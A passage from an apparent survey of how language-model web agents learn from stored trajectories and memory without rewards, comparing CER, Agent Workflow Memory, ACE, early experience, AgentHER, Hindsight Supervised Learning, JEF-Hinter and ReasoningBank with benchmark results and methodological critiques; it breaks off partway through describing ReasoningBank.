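Liu and colleagues ran CER twice, with web pages supplied only as text, to measure how much the lack of a reward lowers the score. In one run, the model took notes on every trajectory as usual, and the agent scored 31.4%. In the other, WebArena's checkers discarded the failed trajectories before the model took notes, and the agent scored 33.5%. Using true labels to remove failures raised the score by 2.1 points, or about 17 tasks.

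This is a small loss, given that more than two-thirds of the trajectories in the first run were failures. A likely reason is that a page summary can be correct even if the task failed. An agent that opens the list of forums and then picks the wrong forum has still learned where the list is. Skills are riskier, because a procedure taken from a failed attempt may have caused the failure. The filtered run also had less than half as many trajectories to learn from, so cleaner notes may have added more than 2.1 points, with part of that gain offset by the smaller number of trajectories. A model that knew which attempts had failed could also have written warnings about them instead of discarding them.

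### Whether CER learned more than the templates

Many WebArena tasks share a template, so Liu and colleagues also measured the share of forum templates that the agent solved at least once. It rose from 44.7% to 60.0%.

The CER paper splits this result into stability, the share of the baseline's solved templates that CER also solved, and plasticity, which measures newly solved ones. Stability was 93%, so CER kept about 41.6 of the baseline's 44.7 points. Plasticity was 141%, so the newly solved templates equalled 41% of the baseline's total, or about 18.3 points. Together these make up the 60%.

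The agent can't have solved these new templates just by copying a successful trajectory from the same template, because the first success in each had no earlier one to copy. But it could have failed one task, taken notes on the pages it saw, and solved the next task from the same template. Running the agent without memory a second time would also gain some templates and lose others, so the lost 7% isn't necessarily a harmful effect of the notes.

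### Human demonstrations and self-guided exploration

The hybrid agent's lead depended on where its offline trajectories came from. The main results used human demonstrations. For the forum tasks, Liu and colleagues also tried a cheaper source, in which GPT-4o explored the site by itself. It was told to discover diverse and interesting tasks by interacting with the pages, and it produced ten trajectories of up to 30 steps each.

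Human demonstrations and self-guided exploration were almost equally useful when the agent learned only offline, giving scores of 33.3% and 31.6%. With only online learning, the agent scored 37.7%. In the hybrid setting, starting from human demonstrations raised this score to 41.2%, while starting from self-guided exploration lowered it to 35.1%.

Liu and colleagues found that the explored trajectories were noisy, with the agent jumping between unrelated actions. The distilling model could find few useful patterns in them, and some of its notes may have misled the agent later. The researchers concluded that CER needs trajectories that pursue a goal.

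The explanation is plausible, but the experiment is small. The published percentages fit a set of 114 forum tasks, of which the online agent solved 43, the hybrid agent with human data 47, and the hybrid agent with explored data 40. A difference of three tasks between single runs can't establish that starting with explored data is worse than starting with none. The human trajectories also differed from the explored ones in being both goal-directed and correct. A third group of trajectories, in which GPT-4o attempted specific tasks and sometimes failed, would have separated these two effects.

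Exploration without people can be more systematic. *Go-Browse* (2025) distinguishes methods that roam a site first and label the results afterwards from methods that propose a task before acting. Independent roaming sessions often revisit the same pages, wasting effort and producing similar demonstrations. *WebChallenger* (2026) explores without a language model. A fixed procedure follows each site's pages depth-first, down to a set limit, and records what it finds. The agent can then choose a few of these pages as bookmarks for a task. The fixed procedure avoids erratic actions, but a map of a site contains less about how to complete a task than a good demonstration.

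### Agent Workflow Memory, the earlier design

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had already built a written memory with offline and online versions in *Agent Workflow Memory*. Its notes are workflows, which resemble CER's skills. Each workflow has a description and a series of steps, and each step contains the state of the page, the reasoning and the action. Workflows can build on one another. On the map site, the agent first learned to find a place by its name, then used those steps to begin a workflow for finding the place's postal code.

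According to its original paper, Agent Workflow Memory works without a ground-truth reward both offline and online, although Liu and colleagues list it among the methods that need one. The offline version learns from example trajectories, normally ones that people have annotated. In the online version, an LLM judge reads each finished trajectory, and only the trajectories it approves become workflows. The online notes are therefore only as reliable as the judge's approvals, but they exclude attempts that the judge recognised as failures. CER differs in that it doesn't use a judge.

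The CER paper also criticizes Agent Workflow Memory for having no retrieval step and putting all of a website's workflows into the context. This is accurate, but the approach was practical with an average of about seven workflows. The same passage describes Agent Workflow Memory as rewriting its whole memory at each update, which is wrong for the online version, which adds new workflows to the existing ones.

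WebArena has no training examples, so Wang and colleagues tested only the online version there. With GPT-4, it solved 35.5% of the tasks. A standard agent that, unlike theirs, also read each page's underlying code scored 23.5%. They report an overall score of 15.0% for a second baseline, which received pages in the same format as their agent. This figure looks like a mistake, because the baseline's scores on the individual sites range from 14.8% to 25.5% and average about 19%. The gain over this baseline was therefore probably about 16 percentage points.

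Their check for template learning is stricter than the one for CER. They ran the online agent on only 197 tasks, one from each template. It scored 33.2%, against 20.5% for the matched baseline, so most of the gain did not depend on seeing the same template twice. The size of the gain did depend on the agents of the time, since *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no average gain on WebArena with a stronger model.

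### Agentic Context Engineering and its playbook

Both of these systems keep their notes short. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, argue that this can lose the details an agent needs. Their system, ACE, maintains a long "playbook" of separate entries, each with an identifier, a piece of advice and two counters for how often it helped or did harm. Three roles share the work, all played by the same model in the main experiments:

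1. The Generator is the agent. It attempts a task with the playbook in its context and notes which entries were useful or misleading.
2. The Reflector examines the trajectory, works out what went wrong or right, and refines its lessons over up to five rounds.
3. The Curator compares these lessons with the playbook and writes only the entries that are missing.

Ordinary code then adds the new entries and updates the counters. It can also compare entries by meaning and remove near-duplicates. Offline, ACE goes through a set of training tasks up to five times and then stops updating the playbook. Online, the agent attempts each test task once, and ACE updates the playbook before the next one.

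The incremental edits are meant to prevent what Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. An earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, had the model rewrite its entire memory at every step. In one AppWorld run, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent with no memory. In an offline run on AppWorld's normal test set, ACE's success rate was 76.2% with incremental edits and 67.3% without them.

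A long playbook adds to the text an agent has to read. In a test on 160 AppWorld tasks, the agent read about 366,000 input tokens per task with a playbook and 172,000 without one. Most of the extra text is the same each time, and a provider that caches it between calls can charge less for it. In one test with GPT-5.1, 92% of the input came from the cache.

The table shows ACE's success rates on AppWorld with DeepSeek-V3.1. The normal set has 168 tasks and the challenge set 417. "True labels" means the Reflector had access to the correct solutions while building the playbook. The rates over all tasks are calculated from the other two columns.

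| Setting | True labels | Normal set | Challenge set | All 585 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | – | 63.7% | 41.5% | 47.9% |
| Offline | Yes | 76.2% | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Offline | No | 75.0% | 54.4% | 60.3% |
| Online | No | 67.9% | 61.4% | 63.2% |
| Hybrid | No | 69.6% | 66.0% | 67.0% |

There is no online result with true labels. Zhang and colleagues label the hybrid row "online" in their main results, but their ablation study shows that this run started with a playbook learned offline. Purely online learning performed worse.

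The ranking of offline and online learning depends on how one averages the results. Zhang and colleagues average four scores: the success rate on each of the two sets and, for each set, the share of scenarios in which the agent solves every variant. On this measure, offline learning without labels scores 57.2 and online learning scores 56.1. However, the online agent solves 17 more of the 585 tasks overall.

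Labels made little difference offline, adding 14 solved tasks out of 585. With GPT-5.1 on the normal set, the offline agent did slightly better without them (67.3% vs. 66.7%). A wrong call to an AppWorld app usually produces an error message, so the Reflector can often find a mistake without seeing the solution.

The label-free runs may still have used some labels, however. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the setting for running without ground truth in ACE's released code only hides the correct answer from the Reflector. The program still decides what to do next based on whether an attempt was correct, so some information about the checker's verdict can reach the learner.

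Asgari and colleagues removed this leak in their own test with GPT-5.5. Over five repeats of 25 AppWorld tasks, online ACE scored 91.2% and the plain agent scored 78.4%. ACE can evidently learn from execution feedback without the leak, though in a second set of AppWorld runs its difference from the plain agent was within the noise.

### When the feedback is unreliable

ACE worked less well where mistakes produced no error message. In FiNER, one of its two finance benchmarks, the model assigns one of 139 categories to figures in financial reports, and a wrong category looks as valid as a right one. In the other, Formula, the model applies financial formulas and can at least check its calculations. The table gives accuracy with DeepSeek-V3.1.

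| Setting | True labels | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | – | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| Offline | Yes | 78.3% | 85.5% |
| Offline | No | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| Online | Yes | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| Online | No | 67.3% | 78.5% |

Without labels, ACE lost nearly all of its offline gain on FiNER, and its online gain became a loss of 3.4 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to misleading entries in the playbook. On Formula, ACE still improved greatly without labels, and the online agent scored two points higher without them. Labels are unlikely to have hurt performance, so differences of about two points are probably noise.

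The other models improved on FiNER when they learned online without labels, by 3.9 points for GPT-OSS-120B, 1.7 for GPT-5.1 and 1.1 for Llama-3.3-70B. Unreliable feedback can therefore make an agent worse than it was at the start, but it doesn't always.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well ACE tolerates harmful lessons by having the Reflector write them deliberately during offline learning on FiNER. Accuracy fell to 66.7% when every lesson was harmful, but was 76.1% when one in five was, about two points below the normal result. This suggests that ACE can tolerate occasional errors, but the other four in five lessons came from a Reflector that had access to the correct answers. A Reflector without labels may make the same mistake repeatedly, leaving no good lessons on that point to outweigh the bad ones.

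Asgari and colleagues found a similar contrast between AppWorld and tau2-bench. In tau2-bench, an agent serves simulated customers and has to follow a company's policy, but it gets no error message when it breaks the policy. Online ACE gained almost 13 points on AppWorld, but in the same experiment it scored 71.2% on tau2-bench, against 74.4% for the plain agent. The loss on tau2-bench is too small to be sure of on its own.

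### Comparing the settings within each system

Agent Workflow Memory most directly tests what happens when deployment differs from the offline trajectories. Wang and colleagues ran all three settings on Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, and its training examples cover some of those sites. One test set has new tasks on familiar websites, another has new websites, and the third has new domains, such as social media after training on shopping. The scores are the share of individual steps the agent got right, because it completed no more than 5% of the tasks in any setting.

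The table sets these results beside those of the other two systems. All the ACE runs here are without labels.

| System and test | No memory | Offline | Online | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CER, WebArena, human demonstrations | 24.3% | 33.4% | 33.2% | 36.7% |
| CER, forum tasks only, self-guided exploration | 22.8% | 31.6% | 37.7% | 35.1% |
| ACE, AppWorld normal set | 63.7% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 69.6% |
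| ACE, AppWorld challenge set | 41.5% | 54.4% | 61.4% | 66.0% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, new tasks | 36.2% | 45.1% | 43.6% | 44.5% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, new websites | 30.1% | 33.7% | 33.9% | 33.3% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, new domains | 18.6% | 32.6% | 35.5% | 34.1% |

Offline learning did best when the test tasks resembled the ones it had learned from. ACE's offline agent beat its online agent by seven points on the normal set but trailed it by seven on the challenge set, which has unfamiliar apps. The pattern was weaker in Agent Workflow Memory, where offline learning was 1.5 points ahead of online learning on familiar websites and 2.9 points behind in new domains.

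On new domains, the offline agent received workflows chosen at random from all the training domains, so a better choice might have closed the gap. Even with these random workflows, it scored 14 points higher than the agent without memory. Most of that gain probably doesn't come from knowledge of the new websites. Part of it may come from the prompt, since the baseline was an older system with a different format.

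Hybrid learning came first in only two of the seven rows. In the other five, the agent did better with offline or online learning alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the offline workflows lowered the quality of the online ones and made the agent use them less well. For ACE on the normal set, the online learning may have caused the harm. The offline agent solved 126 of the 168 tasks with a fixed playbook, while the hybrid agent, which kept changing its playbook during the test, solved 117.

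Asgari and colleagues tested both parts of a hybrid scheme with ACE. They first built a playbook from ten tasks with true labels, which stood in for an expert checking an agent's early work, and then ran ACE without labels. It averaged 84.0% over the two benchmarks, compared with 81.2% when it started with an empty playbook. The benefit of the preparation remains uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference, based on five repeats, ran from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 10.2. In a further test on tau2-bench, using their own version of ACE, an agent with a fixed copy of the prepared playbook scored 3.2 points higher than one that kept updating it from its own unlabelled attempts.

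## Offline learning from collected trajectories

A developer can use old trajectories to train the model's weights before release, instead of distilling them into notes. Training needs a target for each example, and without a reward, the target must come from another source. In imitation learning, the target is the action an expert took in the same situation.

An agent trained by imitation never sees what its own mistakes lead to, and this weakness matters more in longer tasks. If the agent has a 2% chance of leaving the expert's path at each step, it stays on the path through a 30-step task only 55% of the time. In the other 45% of tasks, the demonstrations seldom help it recover, because experts rarely trigger error messages and have to deal with them.

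### Early experience

In early experience, Zhang and colleagues let the agent make such departures during training and record what happens. The procedure starts from expert demonstrations:

1. Take a situation s_i from a demonstration, along with the expert's action a_i.
2. Have the initial model propose K alternative actions, a_i^1 to a_i^K, that differ from the expert's.
3. Execute each alternative from s_i and record the next state, s_i^j.
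4. Store the triple (s_i, a_i^j, s_i^j) and repeat for every step of every demonstration.

In one ALFWorld example, the task is to put two books on a bed, and the agent is standing at a desk with three books on it. The expert takes a book. An alternative is to examine a drawer, for which the simulator returns "Nothing happens." ALFWorld's demonstrations contain 21,031 steps. Each step contributes the expert's action and eight alternatives, which gives 189,279 triples for the first of the two training methods. The alternatives were chosen at random from the permitted actions, so this "experience" did not depend on what the agent itself would have chosen.

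The first method, implicit world modelling, trains the model to predict the next state:

L_IWM = −Σ log p_θ(s_i^j | s_i, a_i^j).

States are text, so predicting them is ordinary next-word prediction. A second stage trains the same model on the expert's actions with the usual imitation loss. The method is "implicit" because whatever the model learned about the environment is stored in the same weights it uses to choose actions, with no separate simulator to consult during a task.

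The second stage is essential, because prediction alone gives the agent no reason to prefer one outcome to another. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, where opening a cabinet may produce a long list of objects irrelevant to the task, while heating a mug produces one short line but meets a condition for success. Their method uses a real success reward to learn which changes matter. In early experience, the agent can learn this only from the demonstrations.

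Their world model was exactly right on 99.7% of new observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but on only 26% of those that revealed unseen objects. These results indicate that a model can learn the rules of a household by predicting states, but can only guess at what the agent hasn't seen, such as the contents of a closed drawer.

The second early-experience method, self-reflection, turns the same outcomes into explanations. The model receives the situation, the expert's action, the alternatives and all the resulting states, and writes an explanation c_i^j of why the expert's action is better. Training then teaches it to produce the explanation and the expert's action from the situation alone:

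L_SR = −Σ log p_θ(c_i^j, a_i | s_i).

Zhang and colleagues give an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop. The user wants a shirt for at most $20, the expert clicks on a blue one for $15, and the alternative is a red one for $30. The explanation is that the red shirt exceeds the budget, while the blue one meets both the style requirement and the price limit. This is meant to teach the agent to check budgets in general. The prompt tells the model which action is the expert's and asks it to justify that choice, so the model has to argue against even an equally good alternative.

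### Results on eight benchmarks

The experiments used three small models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives success rates in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, except on SearchQA, where the score measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
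| ScienceWorld (laboratory procedures) | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (programming tools) | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (multi-step search) | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat imitation in all 48 comparisons (eight benchmarks, three models, two methods) with the same number of training updates. This consistency is stronger evidence than any single gain, since some of the gains could be luck. For example, the rise from 4.9% to 8.5% on WebArena-Lite, a 165-task selection from WebArena, means 14 solved tasks instead of 8.

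The largest gain was on WebShop, where world modelling raised the 3-billion-parameter model from 41.8% to 60.2%. In WebShop, a given kind of click nearly always opens the same kind of page, so the site's behaviour is easy to learn by prediction. Self-reflection did best on TravelPlanner, where an itinerary has to satisfy several constraints at once and most errors are in reasoning.

Training on outcomes also helped the agents cope with unfamiliar conditions. On ALFWorld's out-of-domain tasks, Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 80.5% to 63.3% with imitation training, but only from 85.9% to 78.1% with world modelling. World modelling helped less on BFCLv3, whose harder tasks remove a needed function, leave out an argument or bury the relevant facts in a large amount of data. On these tasks, Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 26.7% to 7.6% with imitation and from 29.3% to 12.9% with world modelling, still losing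 more than half its score.

The extra data can replace some of the demonstrations. On WebShop, early experience with an eighth of the demonstrations, or about 200, did better than imitation with all 1,571. On ALFWorld, it needed half of the demonstrations to beat imitation with the full set. World modelling kept improving as K, the number of alternative actions, increased, but self-reflection worked best with two to four. With more, the alternatives were more likely to include another good action, which weakened the contrast with the expert's action.

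### Explanations without evidence, and preference training

Zhang and colleagues tested whether explanations help when the model hasn't observed any outcomes. Following an earlier method called STaR, they had the model justify each expert action without seeing the alternatives or their results, then trained it on these justifications. Success fell from 47.3% to 25.0% on WebShop and from 80.5% to 74.2% on ALFWorld, which the researchers attribute to invented facts in the justifications. Self-reflection, which uses observed outcomes, raised both scores, so the outcomes seem to make the explanations useful.

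Another comparison used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. With the expert's actions as preferred and the alternatives as rejected, success rose to 53.1% on WebShop and 82.8% on ALFWorld, less than with either early-experience method. Training also collapsed within tens of steps, and the scores overstate DPO's performance because they come from the best copies of the model saved before the collapse. A likely weakness is that DPO treats every rejected action alike, whether it led to an error or just wasted a step.

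In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) later had a 4-billion-parameter model attempt programming tasks, read the test feedback and explain which assumption or decision had mattered. They computed the loss only on the explanations, so the model never trained directly on its actions. After 20 updates, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 44.2% to 49.2%. On individual tasks that the original model had failed in all 64 attempts, training on failures alone raised the success rate to 1.8% on one and 3.3% on another.

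The model makes new attempts throughout training, so this isn't learning from a fixed set of trajectories. The main run also used only problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and selecting them required a checker. But the result is consistent with the STaR comparison, because these explanations also came after the model had observed the consequences of its actions.

### Early experience as preparation for reinforcement learning

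Early experience can provide a better starting point for reinforcement learning when a ground-truth reward is available. Zhang and colleagues tested this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, there is no difference between them to learn from. An untrained Llama-3.2-3B solved no WebShop tasks before GRPO and only 3.9% after it, though Qwen-2.5-7B improved from 0.8% to 64.8%.

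| Preparation of Llama-3.2-3B | WebShop before GRPO | WebShop after | ALFWorld before GRPO | ALFWorld after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 3.9% | 8.6% | 78.9% |
| Imitation | 41.8% | 82.0% | 78.1% | 92.2% |
| World modelling | 60.2% | 92.2% | 83.6% | 97.7% |
| Self-reflection | 52.7% | 89.8% | 85.9% | 99.2% |

The other two models showed the same advantage over imitation on both benchmarks. On WebShop, reinforcement learning narrowed world modelling's lead from 18 points to 10, so the agent could also have used the reward to learn some of what it gained from early experience.

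### What early experience still requires

Early experience uses no rewards in its loss functions, but its data is not entirely free of them. The WebShop and WebArena demonstrations were successful, so a person or program had already judged which attempts succeeded. Four of the benchmarks had no demonstrations, and the researchers used language models to help synthesise them. They also used validation performance to choose how long to train. In WebShop, even the environment's response can contain a reward, because the page after a purchase displays the simulator's score. The one published training example for that page is a summary that mentions the score without giving its value.

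Without expert demonstrations, a method can end up using a reward to choose its training data. To compare early experience with its own method, *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reimplemented implicit world modelling without expert demonstrations. The untrained model attempted each task four times, and the training examples came from the highest-scoring attempt at each task.

The method also needs an environment that can return to a given state. To try eight alternatives at step 12, a developer has to restore a saved copy of the environment from that step eight times, or repeat the first 11 actions before each try. This is easy in a simulator but not on a live booking site, where the available rooms may have changed by the next try.

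### AgentHER and the failed trajectory's other goal

Hindsight relabelling, a technique from robotics, avoids this replay by keeping each trajectory as it stands and pairing it with a request that it does fulfil. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, automates this in four stages:

1. **Failure detection.** A keyword filter or a language model classifies the failure, for example as an incomplete result or a violated constraint. It also decides whether the trajectory contains anything useful and weights it by severity. Trajectories with invented observations or contradictory reasoning drop out.
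2. **Outcome extraction.** A model lists what the agent achieved and which facts it found, with an instruction to leave out anything that the observations don't support.
3. **Relabelling.** GPT-4o-mini writes a new request that the trajectory would fulfil, with a confidence score. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, then checks the request against the trajectory. Both scores normally have to reach a threshold, which worked best at 0.5, and the first model gets up to three tries.
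4. **Packaging.** A program converts the accepted pairs into training data. For imitation, the new request goes with the old trajectory. For DPO, the trajectory under its new request is the preferred example, and the same trajectory under its original request is the rejected one.

If all three tries in Stage 3 fail, the program can fall back on a request whose score from the first model was at least 80% of the threshold. This is a loophole because, according to the published algorithm, the second model never examines that request.

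A worked example shows that two approvals don't guarantee a correct label either. On WebArena's site for software projects, the user had asked for open issues with no update in the last 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered them for recent updates, which left 8, and reported that there were no stale issues. The new request was to list all open issues assigned to the user, with labels and dates. The two models approved it with scores of 0.86 and 0.91.

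Ding presents this as a success, but if 8 of the 11 issues were recent, the other 3 were stale, so the original request had an answer that the agent missed. The agent's final message also fails the new request because it doesn't list the 11 issues. An agent that trains on this pair could learn to answer a request for a list with a count.

For the main experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo produced 3,000 failed and 500 successful trajectories on 612 WebArena tasks, and the pipeline relabelled 2,144 of the failures. The method starts with trajectories already sorted into successes and failures. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on the remaining 200 tasks. Human reviewers estimated what share of the relabels were wrong.

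| Training data | Success rate | Wrong relabels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | – |
| Failures with their original requests | 13.9% | – |
| Successes only | 17.8% | – |
| Random new requests | 20.4% | not measured |
| AgentHER without the confidence threshold | 22.3% | 15.0% |
| AgentHER with one model | 25.7% | 5.9% |
| AgentHER with both models | 26.5% | 2.9% |

AgentHER gained 8.7 points over training on successes alone. However, pairing the trajectories with random requests also gained 2.6 points, so perhaps a third of the improvement has little to do with correct labels. The agent may just be benefiting from more practice with web pages and the format of its actions. Wrong relabels did matter, since removing the threshold lowered the score by 4.2 points. The second model added 0.8 points, or one or two tasks out of 200, which is too few to establish a benefit.

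The tasks were split into training and test sets by task, not by template, so many of the 200 test tasks probably had near-copies in the training set. A transfer test makes it less likely that these near-copies explain the whole gain. After training only on WebArena data, the same model scored 66.6% on ToolBench, a benchmark of calls to online services, compared with 57.1% after training on successes alone.

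Relabelling all 3,000 trajectories cost only $2.98. It works best on trajectories with unfinished tasks or violated constraints, where the agent has usually found something of value. Trajectories that ended in a tool error add only about two points. The thresholds discard some usable data, since reviewers considered 39% of a small sample of rejected relabels valid.

### Hindsight Supervised Learning

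*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relabels successful trajectories as well as failed ones. An agent that completes its task may have achieved other goals on the way, so the paper's method, Hindsight Supervised Learning, looks for every goal achieved in a trajectory. Using it therefore doesn't require knowing whether the original task succeeded.

The agent in the experiments is Llama-3.2-1B, which first learns by imitating demonstrations. At each further training step, it attempts 18 tasks, and a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, reads the trajectories and lists the goals the agent reached. In one case, the agent was supposed to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet but put a mug in the fridge, so the new goal is to put a mug in the fridge. The program cuts each trajectory at the moment the agent first achieved the new goal and keeps the 100 most recent demonstrations.

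These demonstrations contain detours, because the agent was pursuing something else. The larger model therefore marks each action as relevant to the new goal (z_t = 1) or irrelevant (z_t = 0), and the loss ignores the irrelevant ones:

L = −(1/T) Σ z_t · log P_θ(a_t | history, new goal).

The detours remain in the history that the agent reads, but it doesn't learn to repeat them. This is the masking step.

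Reweighting deals with the surplus of easy goals in relabelled data. A demonstration with n relevant actions out of T gets the weight

w = (n/T)^0.8 · n,

and training samples demonstrations in proportion to their weights. The factor n favours longer tasks, and n/T favours direct solutions. With 8 relevant actions out of 10, the weight is 6.7. A three-step task without detours gets 3.0, and the same three relevant actions spread over 30 steps get only 0.48. The final loss gives relabelled data a share of 30% and the original demonstrations 70%.

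The two steps are based on an upper bound on how far the agent's behaviour differs from an expert's. Reweighting is meant to lower the bound by helping the relabelled data cover the situations an expert would meet, and masking is meant to lower it by making the actions in the data more like the expert's. The bound isn't a practical guarantee, because it multiplies the mismatch between relabelled and expert actions by 2(T − 1), which is 78 for a 40-step task. The difference it limits can never exceed 1, so an average mismatch of 2% is enough to make the bound uninformative.

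Experiments provide better evidence for the two steps. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms, with different numbers of demonstrations.

| Training method | 800 | 1,600 | More than 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.2% | 64.2% | 78.4% |
| Full method | 83.6% | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| Without masking | 58.2% | 82.1% | 90.3% |
| Without reweighting | 80.0% | 88.1% | 93.3% |
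| Only the final goals of failed trajectories | 67.9% | 72.4% | 70.2% |

With 800 demonstrations, the full method did better than imitation with four times as many. Masking accounted for nearly all of that gain, probably because a poorly trained agent wanders back and forth a lot. The last row suggests a limit for methods like AgentHER that relabel only failures. As the agent improves, it fails less often, so there is less to relabel. With all the demonstrations, the variant that relabels only failures did worse than plain imitation.

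The gains were much smaller on benchmarks where a trajectory can achieve only one or a few goals. The success rate on PlanCraft, a benchmark of crafting items in Minecraft, rose from 70.0% to 75.1%. On WebShop, where every attempt ends with a single purchase, the average score rose from 63.8 to 67.0.

Li and colleagues checked 200 relabelled demonstrations by hand and found 180 correct. In one of the wrong ones, the agent cooled a tomato with the fridge and stopped, but the demonstration was labelled as putting a cool tomato in the fridge. Training on such a label teaches the agent to stop one step early. Training still produced large gains with about 10% of these labels wrong, though correct demonstrations always made up most of the loss.

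Errors of selection, such as having too few examples of a goal, are harder to detect by checking labels one at a time. Agents seldom examine an object under a lamp by accident, so this goal made up less than 5% of the relabelled data, and the agent trained with 800 demonstrations succeeded at it only 55% of the time. The relabelling model's instructions also listed ALFWorld's six kinds of goal, but there is no such list for office work. Some accidental achievements, such as deleting a customer's record, are not worth learning, and the researchers suggest filtering out useless or harmful goals.

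Hindsight Supervised Learning is offline only in that learning ends before deployment. It collects fresh trajectories throughout training, and using a fixed set instead seems to lower performance. BAGEL, an earlier method that labels a fixed set of the agent's trajectories, averaged 87.1% in unfamiliar rooms over three runs, compared with 96.3% for Hindsight Supervised Learning.

### Written hints from stored trajectories

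Relabelling can also help build a written memory. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) describes a system that draws warnings from a failed trajectory. The system then assigns a new task that fits what the agent did and reruns the agent on that task to obtain positive advice. This increased the share of successful trajectories behind its notes from half to about two-thirds, and improved success on all its benchmarks.

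Nekoei, Jaiswal and colleagues (2025), in *JEF-Hinter*, take the more direct route of distilling successes and failures into hints, as Contextual Experience Replay does offline. Their system is meant for models that a developer can't retrain. It works in three steps:

1. **Zoom.** The text of one web page can exceed 10,000 tokens, so a model first picks the one or two steps that decided the outcome. The prompt keeps all the agent's actions and reasoning but includes page contents only around those steps, which shortens it by 80% to 95%.
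2. **Reflect.** A model turns this material into a one-line hint and a short description of when it applies. It can work from a single trajectory, a pair or a larger group.
3. **Retrieve.** At the start of a new task, another model selects hints that match the goal. A more expensive version searches again at every step.

In one task, the agent had to select several items from a list, but each ordinary click cancelled the previous selection. The resulting hint was to hold the Control key while clicking, and the success rate on this task rose from 60% to 100%.

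The average gains were smaller. On WorkArena-L1, a set of office tasks in the business software ServiceNow, hints raised GPT-5-mini's score from 61% to 68%. Official documentation raised it to 64%, and human hints, written for only 16 difficult cases, raised it to 66%. On WebArena-Lite, hints raised the score from 32% to 34%, which is within the margin of error. The hint store for WebArena-Lite covered 165 tasks, as many as the benchmark contains, so the agent had apparently already attempted the tasks it was tested on. When the researchers excluded hints from the same task, the agent still improved on WorkArena-L1, but any difference on WebArena-Lite was within the margin of error.

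JEF-Hinter never updates the model's weights, but it uses the reward at several points. When it compares two trajectories, it normally chooses a pair with different total rewards and labels them "desired" and "undesired". The hint-writing prompts list the current reward after every step, and zooming removes page contents but keeps the rewards. In a test of data quality, the researchers added trajectories from GPT-5 until each task had at least one success, which requires knowing which attempts succeeded. In the version that searches at every step, the published algorithm even uses the rewards received so far in a new task as part of the search.

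Storing the hints and matching them to a goal don't require a reward. JEF-Hinter can also produce hints from failures alone, and some of these helped on tasks that the agent had never solved. But the model that wrote them had access to rewards showing that every attempt had failed, which a deployed agent wouldn't have.

It is unclear how much of the gain depends on this information. With GPT-5 as both the agent and the hint writer, the WorkArena-L1 score was 66.1% without hints, 71.5% with hints from single, complete trajectories, and 77.0% with hints from zoomed pairs. Nekoei and colleagues attribute the last increase to better-chosen context, but sorting each pair by reward also shows the model which trajectory to copy. A developer without rewards could have an LLM judge sort the pairs. If a lenient judge preferred a failed trajectory to a successful one, the prompt would instruct the model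 to base its hint on the failure.

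## Online learning by adding to memory during deployment

An online agent has to learn something useful from each attempt before the next task arrives. In what researchers call the streaming setting, tasks come one at a time, the agent can't see later ones, and it gets no label showing whether it succeeded. The online versions of Contextual Experience Replay and ACE work this way.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStream*, define the setting formally. The agent starts with an empty memory, S_0 = ∅. It attempts task q_t with the memory from the earlier tasks, S_{t−1}, and then updates it:

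S_t = Evolve(S_{t−1}, τ_t).

Here τ_t contains the request, the agent's steps, its final answer and feedback that needs no outside label, such as an error message or the agent's assessment of its own work. The success rate over the whole stream includes the early tasks, when the agent has few or no notes, so the measured gain understates how much good notes help once the memory has filled up.

Experiments sometimes relax the online setting to save time. In *Just-in-Time Memory* (2026), the agent works through tasks in batches. Every task in a batch uses the same copy of the memory, and an LLM judge guides the updates between batches.

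### The loop in ReasoningBank

*ReasoningBank*, from researchers at Google and two universities, describes a written memory designed for this setting. For each task, the system goes through five steps:

1. It converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It finds the earlier task with the closest embedding and adds the lessons from that task to the agent's instructions.
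2. The agent attempts the task. At each step, it first has to discuss whether it wants to use each lesson.
3. The agent's own model acts as the judge. It reads the request, the trajectory, the final page and the agent's reply, and returns "success" or "failure".
4. The model extracts up to three lessons. After a success, its instructions are to explain why the attempt worked. After a failure, they are to find the cause and a way to prevent it.
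5. The system appends the lessons to the store, without merging or deleting anything.

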